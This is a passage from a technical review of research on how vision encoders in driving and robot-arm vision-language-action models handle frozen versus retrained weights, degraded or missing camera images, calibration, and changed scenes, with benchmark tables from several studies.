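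In a smaller comparison with the simplest kind of policy, retraining the pretrained encoders raised their average from 0.26 to 0.61, closing most of the gap with training from scratch, which gave 0.68.

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the test on much larger models. They turned VLMs into robot policies by adding less than 1 percent new weights, then trained them with the vision encoder either frozen or trainable. All three VLMs they tested this way did much worse with a frozen encoder. On CALVIN, a benchmark of five-task sequences in an unfamiliar simulated scene, the policy built on PaliGemma fell from 3.5 completed tasks to 0.5. Freezing the word embeddings instead made little difference.

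*OpenVLA* retrained the encoder because of early tests with two VLMs. Retraining gave significantly higher success with both, and some policies with frozen encoders moved unstably, so the team stopped testing frozen encoders.

The main exception is *MAPS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which found that freezing usually helped. Its experiments and those of Zhang and colleagues include the same four tasks in SimplerEnv, a simulator for policies trained on recordings of real robots. The table shows average success in percent.

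| Study | Model | Encoder retrained | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 48.0 | 24.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8 | 25.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | PaliGemma | 55.3 | 13.3 |
| Huang and colleagues | MiniVLA-OFT | 13.5 | 20.0 |

The frozen policies did about equally well in the two studies. The studies' results differ because Huang and colleagues' retrained policy succeeded far less often than any of Zhang and colleagues' retrained policies. The comparison is rough because the models and training procedures differ, but it suggests that freezing looks better when retraining has gone badly.

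Freezing only one of MiniVLA-OFT's two encoders worked better than freezing both. The success rate was 30.5 percent with only DINOv2 frozen and 31.0 percent with only SigLIP frozen.

### Why the driving and robot results differ

One possible explanation is that driving needs a broad understanding of the scene while grasping needs exact positions. This fits the scoring, because a driving plan can be more than a metre off and still get full marks, whereas a gripper that far off would miss. It also fits Wang and colleagues' results, where the gap was smallest on the simplest task. But precision can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues found that freezing helped on tasks of the same kind. The compact-policy study included a task that needs sub-millimetre precision, inserting an 8.0-millimetre peg into an 8.1-millimetre hole. Its policy succeeded in 84 percent of trials, but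 the team reports no result with a frozen encoder.

Encoder size explains less, although the DINOv2 encoder has 22 million weights and those in *FROST-Drive* have 300 million to 6 billion. The frozen encoders of InternVL3-14B and InternVL3-38B, with 300 million and 6 billion weights, both scored 8.17. Zhang and colleagues' Qwen encoders have about 700 million weights, and freezing them still halved success in SimplerEnv.

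Dong and colleagues argue that the number of values per token also matters. In their test, the score fell from 8.17 with 5,120 values per token to 7.81 with 4,147, 7.57 with 2,202 and 7.68 with 256. Most of the drop came with the first, small cut, so the step that shrinks the tokens may have done more harm than the smaller size.

The driving scores are open-loop and the robots' success rates are closed-loop, so small errors can build up in the robot tests. This probably widens the gap between frozen and retrained encoders in those tests but doesn't create it, because the compact-policy study's probe is an open-loop test and also found a large difference. Nobody has shown that *FROST-Drive*'s frozen encoder would keep its small lead in closed-loop driving. Its planner also receives the car's recent motion, from which it can predict much of the next five seconds without images. Dong and colleagues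 don't report how well the planner performs when the images are removed.

The amount and variety of training data may matter too. The Waymo scenes total only 22 hours, and the rare events in the test scenes may look quite different from those in training. Retraining a large encoder on so little data could damage the general features it learned in pretraining. LIBERO's tests, by contrast, closely resemble its demonstrations, which favours an encoder that specialises in them. But CALVIN tests policies in an unfamiliar scene, and freezing greatly reduced performance there too. None of these studies varied the amount of data while comparing frozen and retrained encoders, so this explanation is untested.

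The most plausible explanation is a lenient driving score combined with a retraining procedure that may not have worked well. To check this, researchers would have to try several learning rates when retraining InternVL3-14B, then test the frozen and retrained versions in closed-loop driving.

### Choosing an encoder without training a policy

Every comparison so far required training a policy for each encoder, which takes a lot of compute. General tests of VLMs are a poor substitute. Zhang and colleagues found that VLMs' scores on questions about images correlated with robot success on CALVIN, but not on SimplerEnv or LIBERO. They also found that training VLMs on skills that seem useful for robots, such as pointing at a location or judging distances, improved some of those skills but not the policies built on the VLMs.

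Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Alignment*, propose a measure that uses recorded robot movements. They take one image and its instruction from each of thousands of recorded episodes and average the model's tokens into one vector. For each episode they then find the k others with the most similar vectors (k is usually 10) and the k whose subsequent arm movements are most similar. If these sets are V(i) and M(i) for episode i, the basic measure over N episodes is the average overlap,

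(1 / Nk) Σ |V(i) ∩ M(i)|.

The published scores use a refined version that also factors in how similar the vectors are. A high score means scenes the model represents similarly tend to require similar movements.

Across 12 VLAs, the score correlated with success in SimplerEnv at 0.72. Across eight VLMs with no robot training, it correlated at 0.68 with the later success of policies that Zhang and colleagues built on them, compared with −0.15 for question-answering scores. When Xie and colleagues compared a frozen and a retrained version of one policy, freezing reduced alignment by 41 percent and success by 40 percent.

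The measure predicts success poorly in several other tests. Xie and colleagues also scored 14 frozen encoders that an earlier study had tested on 21 simulated tasks. The scores' correlation with success was 0.68 when policies learned from one to five demonstrations per task, but only 0.24 with the most demonstrations. Xie and colleagues suggest that more data can let a policy compensate for a weaker encoder. The correlation was between −0.19 and zero for policies that learned by trial and error from task rewards on the Meta-World and Robosuite benchmarks. Success rates from trial-and-error training vary a lot between runs, which may partly explain the weak correlation.

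On real robots, the correlation across five policies was 0.83, but only for a movement length that the team picked while exploring the data. At the length they had specified in advance, it was 0.43 and not significantly different from zero. Some individual models also did not fit the trend. For example, a version of π0 had the lowest alignment of the 12 VLAs but succeeded more often than four of them.

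The measure may therefore help builders decide which encoders to try first, especially when they have few demonstrations. But it averages over ordinary episodes, so an encoder could score well and still miss a rare hazard.

### What each choice risks

A frozen encoder keeps its original weaknesses, and training the rest of the system may not make up for them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the VLM Qwen3-VL-4B. With its vision encoder frozen throughout, the policy succeeded in 27.6 percent of SimplerEnv trials. Training the language model on robot actions beforehand raised this only to 28.0 percent. When the vision encoder was also trained at that earlier stage and then frozen, success rose to 45.7 percent. The earlier stage used real images, so the encoder had learned more than how to handle simulated ones. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* similarly starts from a VLA whose encoder has already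 been trained on robot data, then freezes the encoder.

Retraining an encoder can create new blind spots, because it may stop representing things it doesn't need for its new training data. Wang and colleagues trained a network from scratch to make a real robot arm reach for a ball. They then froze its encoder and trained a new policy on top to pick up the ball and drop it into a bucket. The new policy failed in all 20 trials. When they trained the encoder on the second task instead, two kinds of policy succeeded in 70 and 100 percent of trials. Both tasks show the same kinds of scene, but reaching for the ball did not require the first encoder to represent the bucket.

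Pretrained encoders can lose information in this way too. Huang and colleagues cite work on a robot model called ReVLA, in which DINOv2's depth maps became nearly uniform after training on robot actions. They also cite *Don't Blind Your VLA*, which found that retrained models attend to irrelevant parts of unfamiliar images and map different scenes to a narrower range of embeddings. That narrowing would make erroneous agreement more likely.

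One of Huang and colleagues' tests shows both risks. They told a simulated arm to put a bowl on a plate. The fully retrained policy reached for a cabinet instead of the bowl. With the vision encoders frozen, the policy grasped the bowl but couldn't place it accurately on the plate.

Huang and colleagues propose a compromise in which all the weights can change, but the early vision layers must stay close to their original values while later layers have more freedom. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) instead repairs a model after robot training by merging its weights with those of the original VLM. Both methods change the model, so test results for the original encoder no longer fully apply. Builders who freeze a published encoder can reuse other people's tests of it, but those who retrain it have to test their own version. Their tests need to include rare scenes missing from their driving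 or robot data, where new blind spots are most likely.

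## Driving models tested on degraded and missing camera images

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, a benchmark that tests vision-language models (VLMs) on clear, damaged and entirely black images. People did much worse on damaged images, while most VLMs' scores barely changed. Those models may be robust, or they may not be using the images much. The black images can help distinguish these explanations, and several models scored about as well with them as with clear images.

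### Answers without an image

DriveBench tests 12 VLMs on 1,261 questions about 200 moments from DriveLM, a dataset of questions and answers about real street scenes. The models are GPT-4o, nine open general models and two models fine-tuned for driving. The questions cover perception (what an object is doing), prediction (what it will do next), planning (what the car should do) and behaviour (how the car will steer and how fast it will go).

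The team then repeated the questions with 15 kinds of image damage. Five imitate weather and lighting, such as snow or darkness, and two imitate water or an obstacle on the lens. The others imitate camera failures, blur and transmission errors. The table gives scores out of 100 for the two tasks that people also attempted, with the damaged-image scores averaged over all 15 kinds.

| | Perception: clean | Damaged | Black | Behaviour: clean | Damaged | Black |
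|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 47.7 | 38.3 | – | 69.5 | 54.1 | – |
| GPT-4o | 35.4 | 35.3 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 44.3 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 23.4 | 23.4 | 22.4 | 33.0 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.0 | 27.9 | 35.2 | 49.1 | 47.7 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 30.1 | 26.9 | 17.7 | 51.3 | 49.8 | 39.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | 32.4 | 32.7 | 33.6 | 54.6 | 40.8 | 20.1 |

The scoring includes credit for written explanations, which people didn't have to give, so scores in the first row can be compared with each other but not with those in other rows. Measured by accuracy alone, people answered 93.3 percent of the perception questions correctly with clean images. GPT-4o answered 59.0 percent correctly with clean images and 59.5 percent with black ones. Guessing would give about 33 percent.

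Damage to an image can only remove the part of a score that came from the image. For GPT-4o's perception answers, that part was too small to measure, so fog barely changed the score. A score that stays stable for this reason is a warning of silent failure, because the model describes the road just as fluently when the image doesn't show it. InternVL2's drop on the behaviour questions is in one respect more encouraging, because it suggests the model had been using the images.

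The models could do well on black images because the questions contain hints. Many questions name the camera and the object's position in the frame, which lets a model guess how a car there is likely to be moving. Models can also do well by guessing common answers. In the original DriveLM data, "going straight" is correct for 78.6 percent of the behaviour questions. The team rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, but models still have a bias towards common answers from their training.

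Some models behaved differently. With black images, Qwen2-VL-72B's perception accuracy fell from 60.0 to 23.5 percent, and Phi-3's fell from 54.5 to 17.5 percent. Both scores were lower than random guessing would give, perhaps because the models sometimes declined to answer. A refusal counts as an error on this test but would be the safer response in a car.

### How the scoring hid the problem

GPT-3.5 graded each written answer against a reference answer, giving points for correctness, reasoning and clarity. In one example with lost frames, GPT-4o listed objects visible in the remaining images and scored 60, while LLaVA-NeXT included objects not visible in those images and scored 58.

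The grader also gave higher scores when it had less information. It gave the same answer 86 points when it had only the grading rules and the two answers, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it had a description of the object too. Older measures, which count the words an answer shares with the reference, were worse. They ranked the fine-tuned DriveLM model far ahead of the others, mainly because it had learned the reference answers' phrasing during fine-tuning.

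A model can give a correct answer for a bad reason. Given a motion-blurred image, GPT-4o answered that the car was driving fast and steering slightly left. The answer matched the reference and scored 100 points, but the researchers found that blur itself makes GPT-4o more likely to answer "driving fast".

Xie, Kong and colleagues also tested whether models detect the damage. When a question mentioned it, for example as a snowy day, most models' accuracy dropped, and some responded that the image didn't allow an answer. They rarely gave this response without the hint. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 identified the type of weather damage in 69.7 percent of cases when asked directly, yet it kept answering "going ahead" to driving questions whatever the damage. Its CLIP encoder had evidently passed on signs that the image was poor, but the language model didn't use them unless prompted.

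That is the closest DriveBench comes to locating a fault. Its other scores measure each model as a whole, and separating perceptual failures from cognitive ones would require probing the embeddings.

### Confidence that doesn't fall with accuracy

A planner could cope with a poor image if the model's confidence fell along with its accuracy. If that confidence is calibrated, 80 percent of the answers given with 80 percent confidence are correct. A common measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

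ECE = Σ (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where group b contains n_b of the n answers. If a model gives 100 answers at 90 percent confidence and gets 60 right, it is overconfident and its ECE is 30 points.

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy and confidence of five models on four sets of driving questions. One model was Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's open driving VLA, which can also answer questions in words. The team added glare, fog, motion blur or blurred patches imitating a dirty lens to the images. Glare did the most harm on NuScenes-QA-mini, a set of 1,117 questions on topics such as the number and status of objects.

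| Model | Accuracy (%): clean | Glare | ECE: clean | Glare | AUROC: clean | Glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 | 29.5 | 49.5 | 63.4 | 67.0 | 60.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 | 29.8 | 54.7 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 | 37.2 | 29.5 | 40.4 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 | 36.4 | 23.8 | 22.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 50.0 | 45.1 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 51.7 | 55.2 |

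If Qwen3.5 was overconfident in every group, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That gives 91.6 percent on clean images and 92.9 percent under glare, a slight rise, while its accuracy fell by almost a third. A car that slowed down whenever the model's confidence fell below 80 percent would probably have slowed rarely.

The AUROC columns measure whether a model is less certain about its wrong answers than about its right ones. Each value is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50 is no better than guessing. The team used an uncertainty score that also accounts for how much an answer depends on the relevant parts of the image. Under glare, LLaVA-OneVision's AUROC fell close to 50.

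A well-calibrated model can still give no useful warning, as in the earlier example of a pedestrian hidden by glare. DriveFusionQA came close to this on clean images from DrivingVQA, a dataset based on French driving-theory tests. It had the lowest ECE of the five models, 13.5, but its AUROC was 49.0, about chance level.

On DrivingVQA, no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.2 points under any of the four kinds of image damage. DriveBench gives a reason to be wary of this stability, because models may answer driving-theory questions partly from general knowledge. Mammen and colleagues did not test the models without images, which would have shown whether they did. On STRIDE-QA, which asks for distances and headings, the best score on undamaged images was only 18.1 percent, so damage could not lower scores much further. The fourth set has 50 questions, so a single answer changes the score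 by 2 points.

The study can't establish whether the encoder caused the errors. Glare removed some of the information before the image reached the encoder. At its strongest setting, the simulated glare turns everything within about 270 pixels of its centre white, so no encoder could detect a car hidden there. Fog only reduces contrast, which may be why it lowered Qwen3.5's score by just 1.5 points.

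### A remedy without retraining

The team also tried Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA), a training-free method that uses a model's own attention to find the relevant parts of an image and strengthens their influence on the answer. It raised Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy on DrivingVQA by 7.4 points on clean images and by 6.7 to 7.8 points on degraded ones. It also recovered 5.4 of the 12.6 points that Qwen3.5 had lost to glare on NuScenes-QA-mini.

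VEA lowered LLaVA-OneVision's score on NuScenes-QA-mini by up to 4 points and reduced Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy on STRIDE-QA in every condition. Mammen and colleagues attribute the STRIDE-QA losses to VEA's lack of information about motion, which those questions need. On DrivingVQA, Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy improved, but its calibration and the ability of its confidence scores to separate right from wrong answers both got worse.

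VEA usually added less than a second per question, but it added up to 3 seconds for DriveFusionQA on STRIDE-QA, which is a long delay in a moving car. Builders would also need to know beforehand which combinations of model and task benefit, because the study found no general rule.

### From a noisy image to a planned path

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested the earlier Alpamayo R1, which outputs both a path and a one-sentence reason for it. Unlike a verbal answer, the path shows where the car would go. It has 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. Both researchers work for NVIDIA, which developed the model. They applied eight changes to each of 1,996 recorded driving clips: four strengths of random pixel noise, two of fog, a darker image and a brighter one. This gave 15,968 altered clips.

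In one clip, the model's stated reason on the clean images was to keep its distance from the vehicle directly ahead. After the researchers added the strongest noise, the reason became "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention." The plan changed from following to free cruising, without the necessary slowing for the vehicle ahead. The new reason expressed no doubt, and the model's wording for a clear lane is the same whether the images are good or bad.

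The stated reason and the path often change together. The path moved by 4.1 metres on average when the reason stayed the same word for word, and by 21.8 metres when it changed. These distances combine the shifts at all 64 points. If they are square roots of summed squares, as the paper's formula indicates, dividing by 8 gives a typical shift per point of 0.5 and 2.7 metres. The paper describes a combined deviation above 5 metres as enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed, but by the same calculation, 5 metres combined is a typical shift of about 0.6 metres per point.

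The changed explanation and the new path could both result from the same damaged embeddings, so the explanation didn't necessarily cause the path. When the researchers suppressed the explanations, average path error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres, so generating the text may help planning. They caution that suppressing the explanations also changed how many tokens the model could produce.

In this example, the vehicle seems to be missing from the embeddings, though the study didn't examine them. The Qwen3-VL encoder may have lost the vehicle, or the rest of the model may have failed to use a faint trace of it. Severe noise also destroys detail in the image itself. Probing the encoder's output for the vehicle, with and without noise in the image, would help distinguish these explanations.

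### Why average error looked mild

Alpamayo R1's paths were on average 2.00 metres from the recorded path with clean images and 2.30 metres from it with the strongest noise. Yet that noise moved 70.6 percent of paths by more than 5 metres on the combined measure. The average error can change little when paths move this much because it measures distance from the recorded path, not from the model's path with clean images. For example, a path that moves from 2 metres left of the recorded path to 2 metres right of it has the same error.

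Some of this movement may have little to do with perception. The weakest noise added only 0.01 metres to the average error but changed 18.1 percent of the explanations. The model picks its words partly at random. The researchers fixed the random seed, but a slight shift in probabilities can still make the same random number select a different word. Running the model on the clean images with several seeds would show how much its plans vary even when the images stay the same.

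In *When and How Severely*, a second paper on the same data, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) looked for the noise level at which each type of scene becomes unsafe. A scene type passes at a given level if its average error stays within 15 percent of its value without noise. Such limits could help define a vehicle's operational design domain. They also grouped the 5,443 pairs with changed explanations by how far the path moved, and found that six bands fitted best.

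| Band | Average combined deviation (m) | Typical shift per point (m) | Share of pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 35 |
| C1 | 16.0 | 2.0 | 31 |
| C2 | 29.4 | 3.7 | 17 |
| C3 | 47.2 | 5.9 | 11 |
| C4 | 76.0 | 9.5 | 4 |
| C5 | 124.2 | 15.5 | 1 |

Two sets of errors can have the same average but different shares of severe errors. For example, the average is 20 metres if 100 paths all move by 20 metres, or if 90 move by 10 metres and the other 10 move by 110. In the data, the strongest noise and the brighter image gave similar averages among pairs with changed explanations, 23.3 and 21.0 metres. However, 7.5 percent of the noise cases fell in bands C4 and C5, compared with 4.9 percent of the brightness cases.

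The next table lists the noise limits and the share of severe deviations (C4 or C5). The last column is that share multiplied by the proportion of pairs whose explanation changed, so it excludes any severe deviations where the explanation stayed the same.

| Scene type | Clips | Clean error (m) | Highest noise level passed | Severe, % of pairs with changed explanation | Severe, % of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
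| Lane keeping | 213 | 1.31 | 50 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 | 50 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 | 70 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Right turn | 40 | 3.11 | 70 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| Stop signal | 302 | 2.47 | 70 | 11.8 | 2.9 |
| Intersection | 344 | 2.12 | 70 | 8.8 | 3.1 |
| Nudging right | 7 | 1.94 | 30 | 13.6 | 5.4 |

The model still passed the stop-signal test at noise level 70, the highest tested, but its share of severe deviations there was four times as high as in lane keeping. The researchers suggest that traffic lights and crossing traffic remain recognizable because they are high-contrast, but that when the model gets them wrong, its plan switches between stopping and driving on. Lane-keeping errors begin at lower noise levels and stay smaller.

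The severity difference is better supported than the noise limits. Across all clips in these seven scene types, the average error at level 70 was 2.214 metres, half a centimetre over the allowance of 2.209, so the overall limit dropped to 50. Stop signals passed partly because their clean error was already high. *Lost in Fog* reports that their error rose by up to 0.36 metres, just within their allowance of 0.37. Following scenes failed with a smaller rise, up to 0.34 metres, because their allowance was only 0.26. When the researchers resampled the clips, stop signals passed at level 70 only 56 percent of the time. The seven clips of nudging around an obstacle are too few to support any conclusion.

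The six bands may not reflect six kinds of decision inside the model, because a smooth distribution with a long tail can also produce several bands in this kind of analysis. The researchers treat them only as a description of their data. The bands also don't measure harm, because the study recorded no collisions. The harm from a shift in the path depends on where it happens, so a shift of half a metre may be too much beside a cyclist even though 10 metres can be harmless on an empty road.

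### What happens when the car moves

*Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared open-loop and closed-loop results for one model, Impromptu-VLA. The model receives a front camera image and text that includes the car's motion over the past three seconds. In the open-loop test, removing the image raised the average path error only from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. Recent motion is enough to predict most ordinary driving, which is also a concern for *FROST-Drive*'s planner.

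The closed-loop test ran each scenario 30 times in NeuroNCAP, a simulator of dangerous encounters. The team altered either the image before it entered the encoder or the tokens the encoder produced.

| Change | Where | Open-loop error (m) | Closed-loop safety score | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.311 | 1.555 | 76.6 |
| Random noise instead of the image | Before encoder | 0.323 | 1.471 | 73.7 |
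| No image | Before encoder | 0.333 | 1.328 | 79.3 |
| Resolution cut by 90% | Before encoder | 0.319 | 1.066 | 85.0 |
| Random 90% of tokens removed | After encoder | 0.322 | 1.396 | 78.8 |
| Token positions shuffled | After encoder | 0.317 | 1.310 | 81.4 |

A very coarse image led to more collisions than no image. This may be because a coarse picture of a road still produces tokens resembling those of a clear road, and the model uses them as if the image were clear. If so, this is a silent failure that reaches the controls.

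This study comes closer than the others to locating the fault, because it changes the encoder's input and output separately. Coarse images had a larger effect than removing tokens, and He and colleagues conclude that forming a meaningful representation matters more than keeping many tokens. But the two cuts aren't equal, because reducing each side of an image by 90 percent leaves 1 percent of the pixels, while removing 90 percent of the tokens leaves 10 percent of them. Some results are also erratic. Removing half the tokens at random did slightly more harm than removing 90 percent, and shuffling large blocks of tokens improved the safety score by 8 percent.

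In one scenario, a stationary car blocked the road. The model began to brake when given the full image, and continued towards the car when given no image. It still braked when the team removed 75 percent of the image tokens, so the remaining tokens must have held some sign of the car, but it braked less strongly than when they shuffled all the tokens. However, the model collided in 76.6 percent of scenarios even with intact images, so the benchmark mostly compares degrees of failure.

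Closed-loop scores can also mislead. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) examined Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark in the CARLA simulator. Across eight models, the benchmark's comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the time a vehicle spent standing still. A car that stopped because its camera images were degraded or missing would therefore score well on comfort.

One mistake can also lead to others, as the theory of imitation learning predicts. *SteerVLA* (2026) reports that its driving model sometimes failed to recover safely after an early or aggressive lane change, probably because its training data consisted mostly of expert driving.

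*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) tests a method for combining camera and lidar data when one or both are degraded. It replays each simulated route three times, once with the camera degraded, once with the lidar degraded and once with both, and compares the results with those of similar models that lack the method. Its driving model isn't a VLM, but the design would suit one that has both sensors.

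Tests with real cars remain small. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a full-size car running a model called ReCogDrive encountered a pedestrian dummy on a closed track. Even with undegraded images, the safety driver had to brake in four of five trials. After further training on the model's failures, the car passed safely in four of five. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five.

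## Robot arms tested in changed scenes

Closed-loop tests are easier to run with robot arms than with cars, because a simulated arm can attempt a task thousands of times and a failed grasp harms nobody. Unlike tests on recorded images, closed-loop tests show whether the policy corrects an error or makes it worse after receiving the next image.

Suppose a camera looks straight down at a table, and a policy moves the gripper by the offset it sees between the gripper and a cup. If someone turns the camera by 30 degrees, every movement is 30 degrees off course. With the cup 10 centimetres away, the gripper is 5.2 centimetres from it after one movement, 2.7 after two and 1.4 after three, so it eventually reaches the cup. If the camera is turned by 75 degrees instead, the distances are 12.2, 14.8 and 18.0 centimetres, so the gripper moves further from the cup each time.

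Real policies don't follow such a simple rule, and the demonstrations they learn from seldom show an arm recovering from a mistake, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RobustVLA*.

### Seven changes to familiar tasks

*LIBERO-Plus* changes one aspect of the scene at a time in the 40 simulated tasks of the LIBERO benchmark. It moves the external camera, starts the arm in a different pose, blurs or fogs the images, adds or moves objects, alters the lighting, replaces the background textures, or rewords the instruction. The table gives the success rates of ten policies in percent.

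| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Image noise | Objects | Light | Background | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 81.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 51.4 | 72.3 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 73.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all tasks together | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
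| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 80.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 61.0 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 63.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 25.3 | 34.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 71.8 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 17.6 | 63.9 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 67.0 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 12.2 | 39.4 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 44.2 |
| Average | 90.6 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 50.8 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 67.5 | 65.3 |

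Moving the camera lowered average success the most, by 62 percentage points. A new starting pose lowered it by 60 points, but that change isn't purely visual, because the arm also has to follow a different path. New backgrounds lowered it by only 23 points. The tests turned the camera in place by 2 to 10 degrees, moved it back to as much as twice its original distance, or swung it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. The abstract of *LIBERO-Plus* describes the changes as modest, which is true of only some of these camera changes.

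The test moves only the external camera, so a policy that also has a wrist camera still gets one familiar view. After the external camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7 percent of trials with a wrist camera and 16.8 percent without one. In a separate test, the team replaced the external view with black frames, and three models still succeeded in 43.0 to 67.3 percent of trials. When both views were black, success fell almost to zero, which shows that these policies use their images, unlike some of the driving models.

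The choice of pretrained encoder explains little of the variation. OpenVLA, UniVLA and the OpenVLA-OFT version without a wrist camera all started from the same paired SigLIP–DINOv2 encoder, yet under changed light they succeeded in 4.4, 59.1 and 68.2 percent of trials. π0 and π0-fast use the same VLM and therefore the same encoder design, but when the camera changed, π0 succeeded in 15.8 percent of trials and π0-fast in 66.4 percent. Their main difference is that π0-fast outputs its movements as tokens. Most of these models' encoders were retrained on robot data, so the results don't isolate the encoder's contribution or show how frozen encoders would perform.

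Some of the failures look like faults in the policy rather than the encoder. Adding distracting objects made little difference to several models, but moving the target object sharply lowered success, which suggests that the policies had partly memorised the objects' positions. When the team told the arm to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, it usually still reached for the soup. A policy that has memorised the soup's position will miss when the soup moves, even if the embedding records the new position perfectly.

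Combined changes also do more harm than their separate effects would predict. If two changes each cut success to 80 percent of its normal level, independent effects would leave it at 64 percent. In 2,000 repeated trials of each pairing, OpenVLA-OFT consistently succeeded less often than independent effects would predict.

Training on changed scenes made OpenVLA-OFT much better at handling camera changes. The team replayed LIBERO's recorded movements in altered scenes, kept more than 20,000 successful runs and trained the model further on them. On the final version of the benchmark, success after camera changes rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent, though the training views differed from the test views by only 5 degrees. Success from new starting poses rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent, probably because the extra data included no such poses.

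### Correcting only the visual side

When a camera moves, the encoder may lose information the policy needs, or it may keep the information but in a form the policy doesn't recognise. In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to repair π0.5, a successor to π0 with a SigLIP encoder, by changing only its visual part. From new camera positions, π0.5 succeeded in 48.5 percent of trials on the LIBERO tasks.

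Their smallest repair leaves all of the model's weights fixed and adjusts each visual token F before the language model receives it:

F̂ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β,

where ⊙ means multiplying number by number. The lists γ and β have 2,048 numbers each and are the same for every token in every image, so training sets only 4,096 numbers. It needs one demonstration of each task from the new viewpoint.

| What was trained | Weights trained | Success from new viewpoints (%) |
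|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 48.5 |
| Scale and shift of the visual tokens | 4,096 | 87.1 |
| Low-rank adapters in the vision encoder | 4.7 million | 90.8 |
| Low-rank adapters across the model | 467 million | 90.3 |

This is the best available evidence that the fault can lie in the encoder's output rather than in the policy. The policy's weights were the same before and after the repair, and 4,096 numbers are far too few to teach an arm 40 tasks, so the ability to do them must already have been in the policy's weights. The repair also can't restore information that the encoder had lost, because it applies the same scale and shift to every image. The embeddings must therefore have contained most of the information the policy needed, but their values had drifted away from those it was trained on.

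The experiment shows a mismatch between the encoder and the language model that a small change at their boundary can mostly remove, but it doesn't prove that the encoder alone is at fault. If a linear adapter connects the two, its weights could absorb the same scale and shift, and engineers might then call the repair a change to the policy. Li and colleagues don't report training an equally small correction inside the action expert, which would be a useful comparison. The closest method they test adds 131,000 trainable numbers as extra tokens beside the image and the text. It succeeded in 75.1 percent of trials, averaged over changes of camera, light, texture and noise, compared with 83.6 percent for the unrepaired model, so where the correction is made seems to matter more than its size.

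Li and colleagues also give a mathematical justification, but it is weaker than their experiment. They assume that small changes in an embedding cause only small changes in the policy's actions, and prove that a repair restores the original behaviour if it brings the embeddings close to one average embedding from the old viewpoint. Setting every number in γ to −1 and β to that average would meet this condition perfectly, but every image would then produce the same embedding, so the policy would get no information from the camera.

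The evidence for the repair is also limited to changes in camera position. The unrepaired model already succeeded in 93.5 to 96.2 percent of trials under changed light, changed textures and image noise, so the repair could add little.

The smallest repair leaves the encoder untouched, which is encouraging for builders who freeze theirs. It also seems to work better than broad training on other viewpoints. On the same new camera positions, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on the LIBERO-Plus data averaged only 65.2 percent, and 42.1 percent for the largest shifts. But somebody has to notice that the camera has moved and record new demonstrations, and until then the arm will run on the drifted embeddings.

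### Repairing the image before encoding

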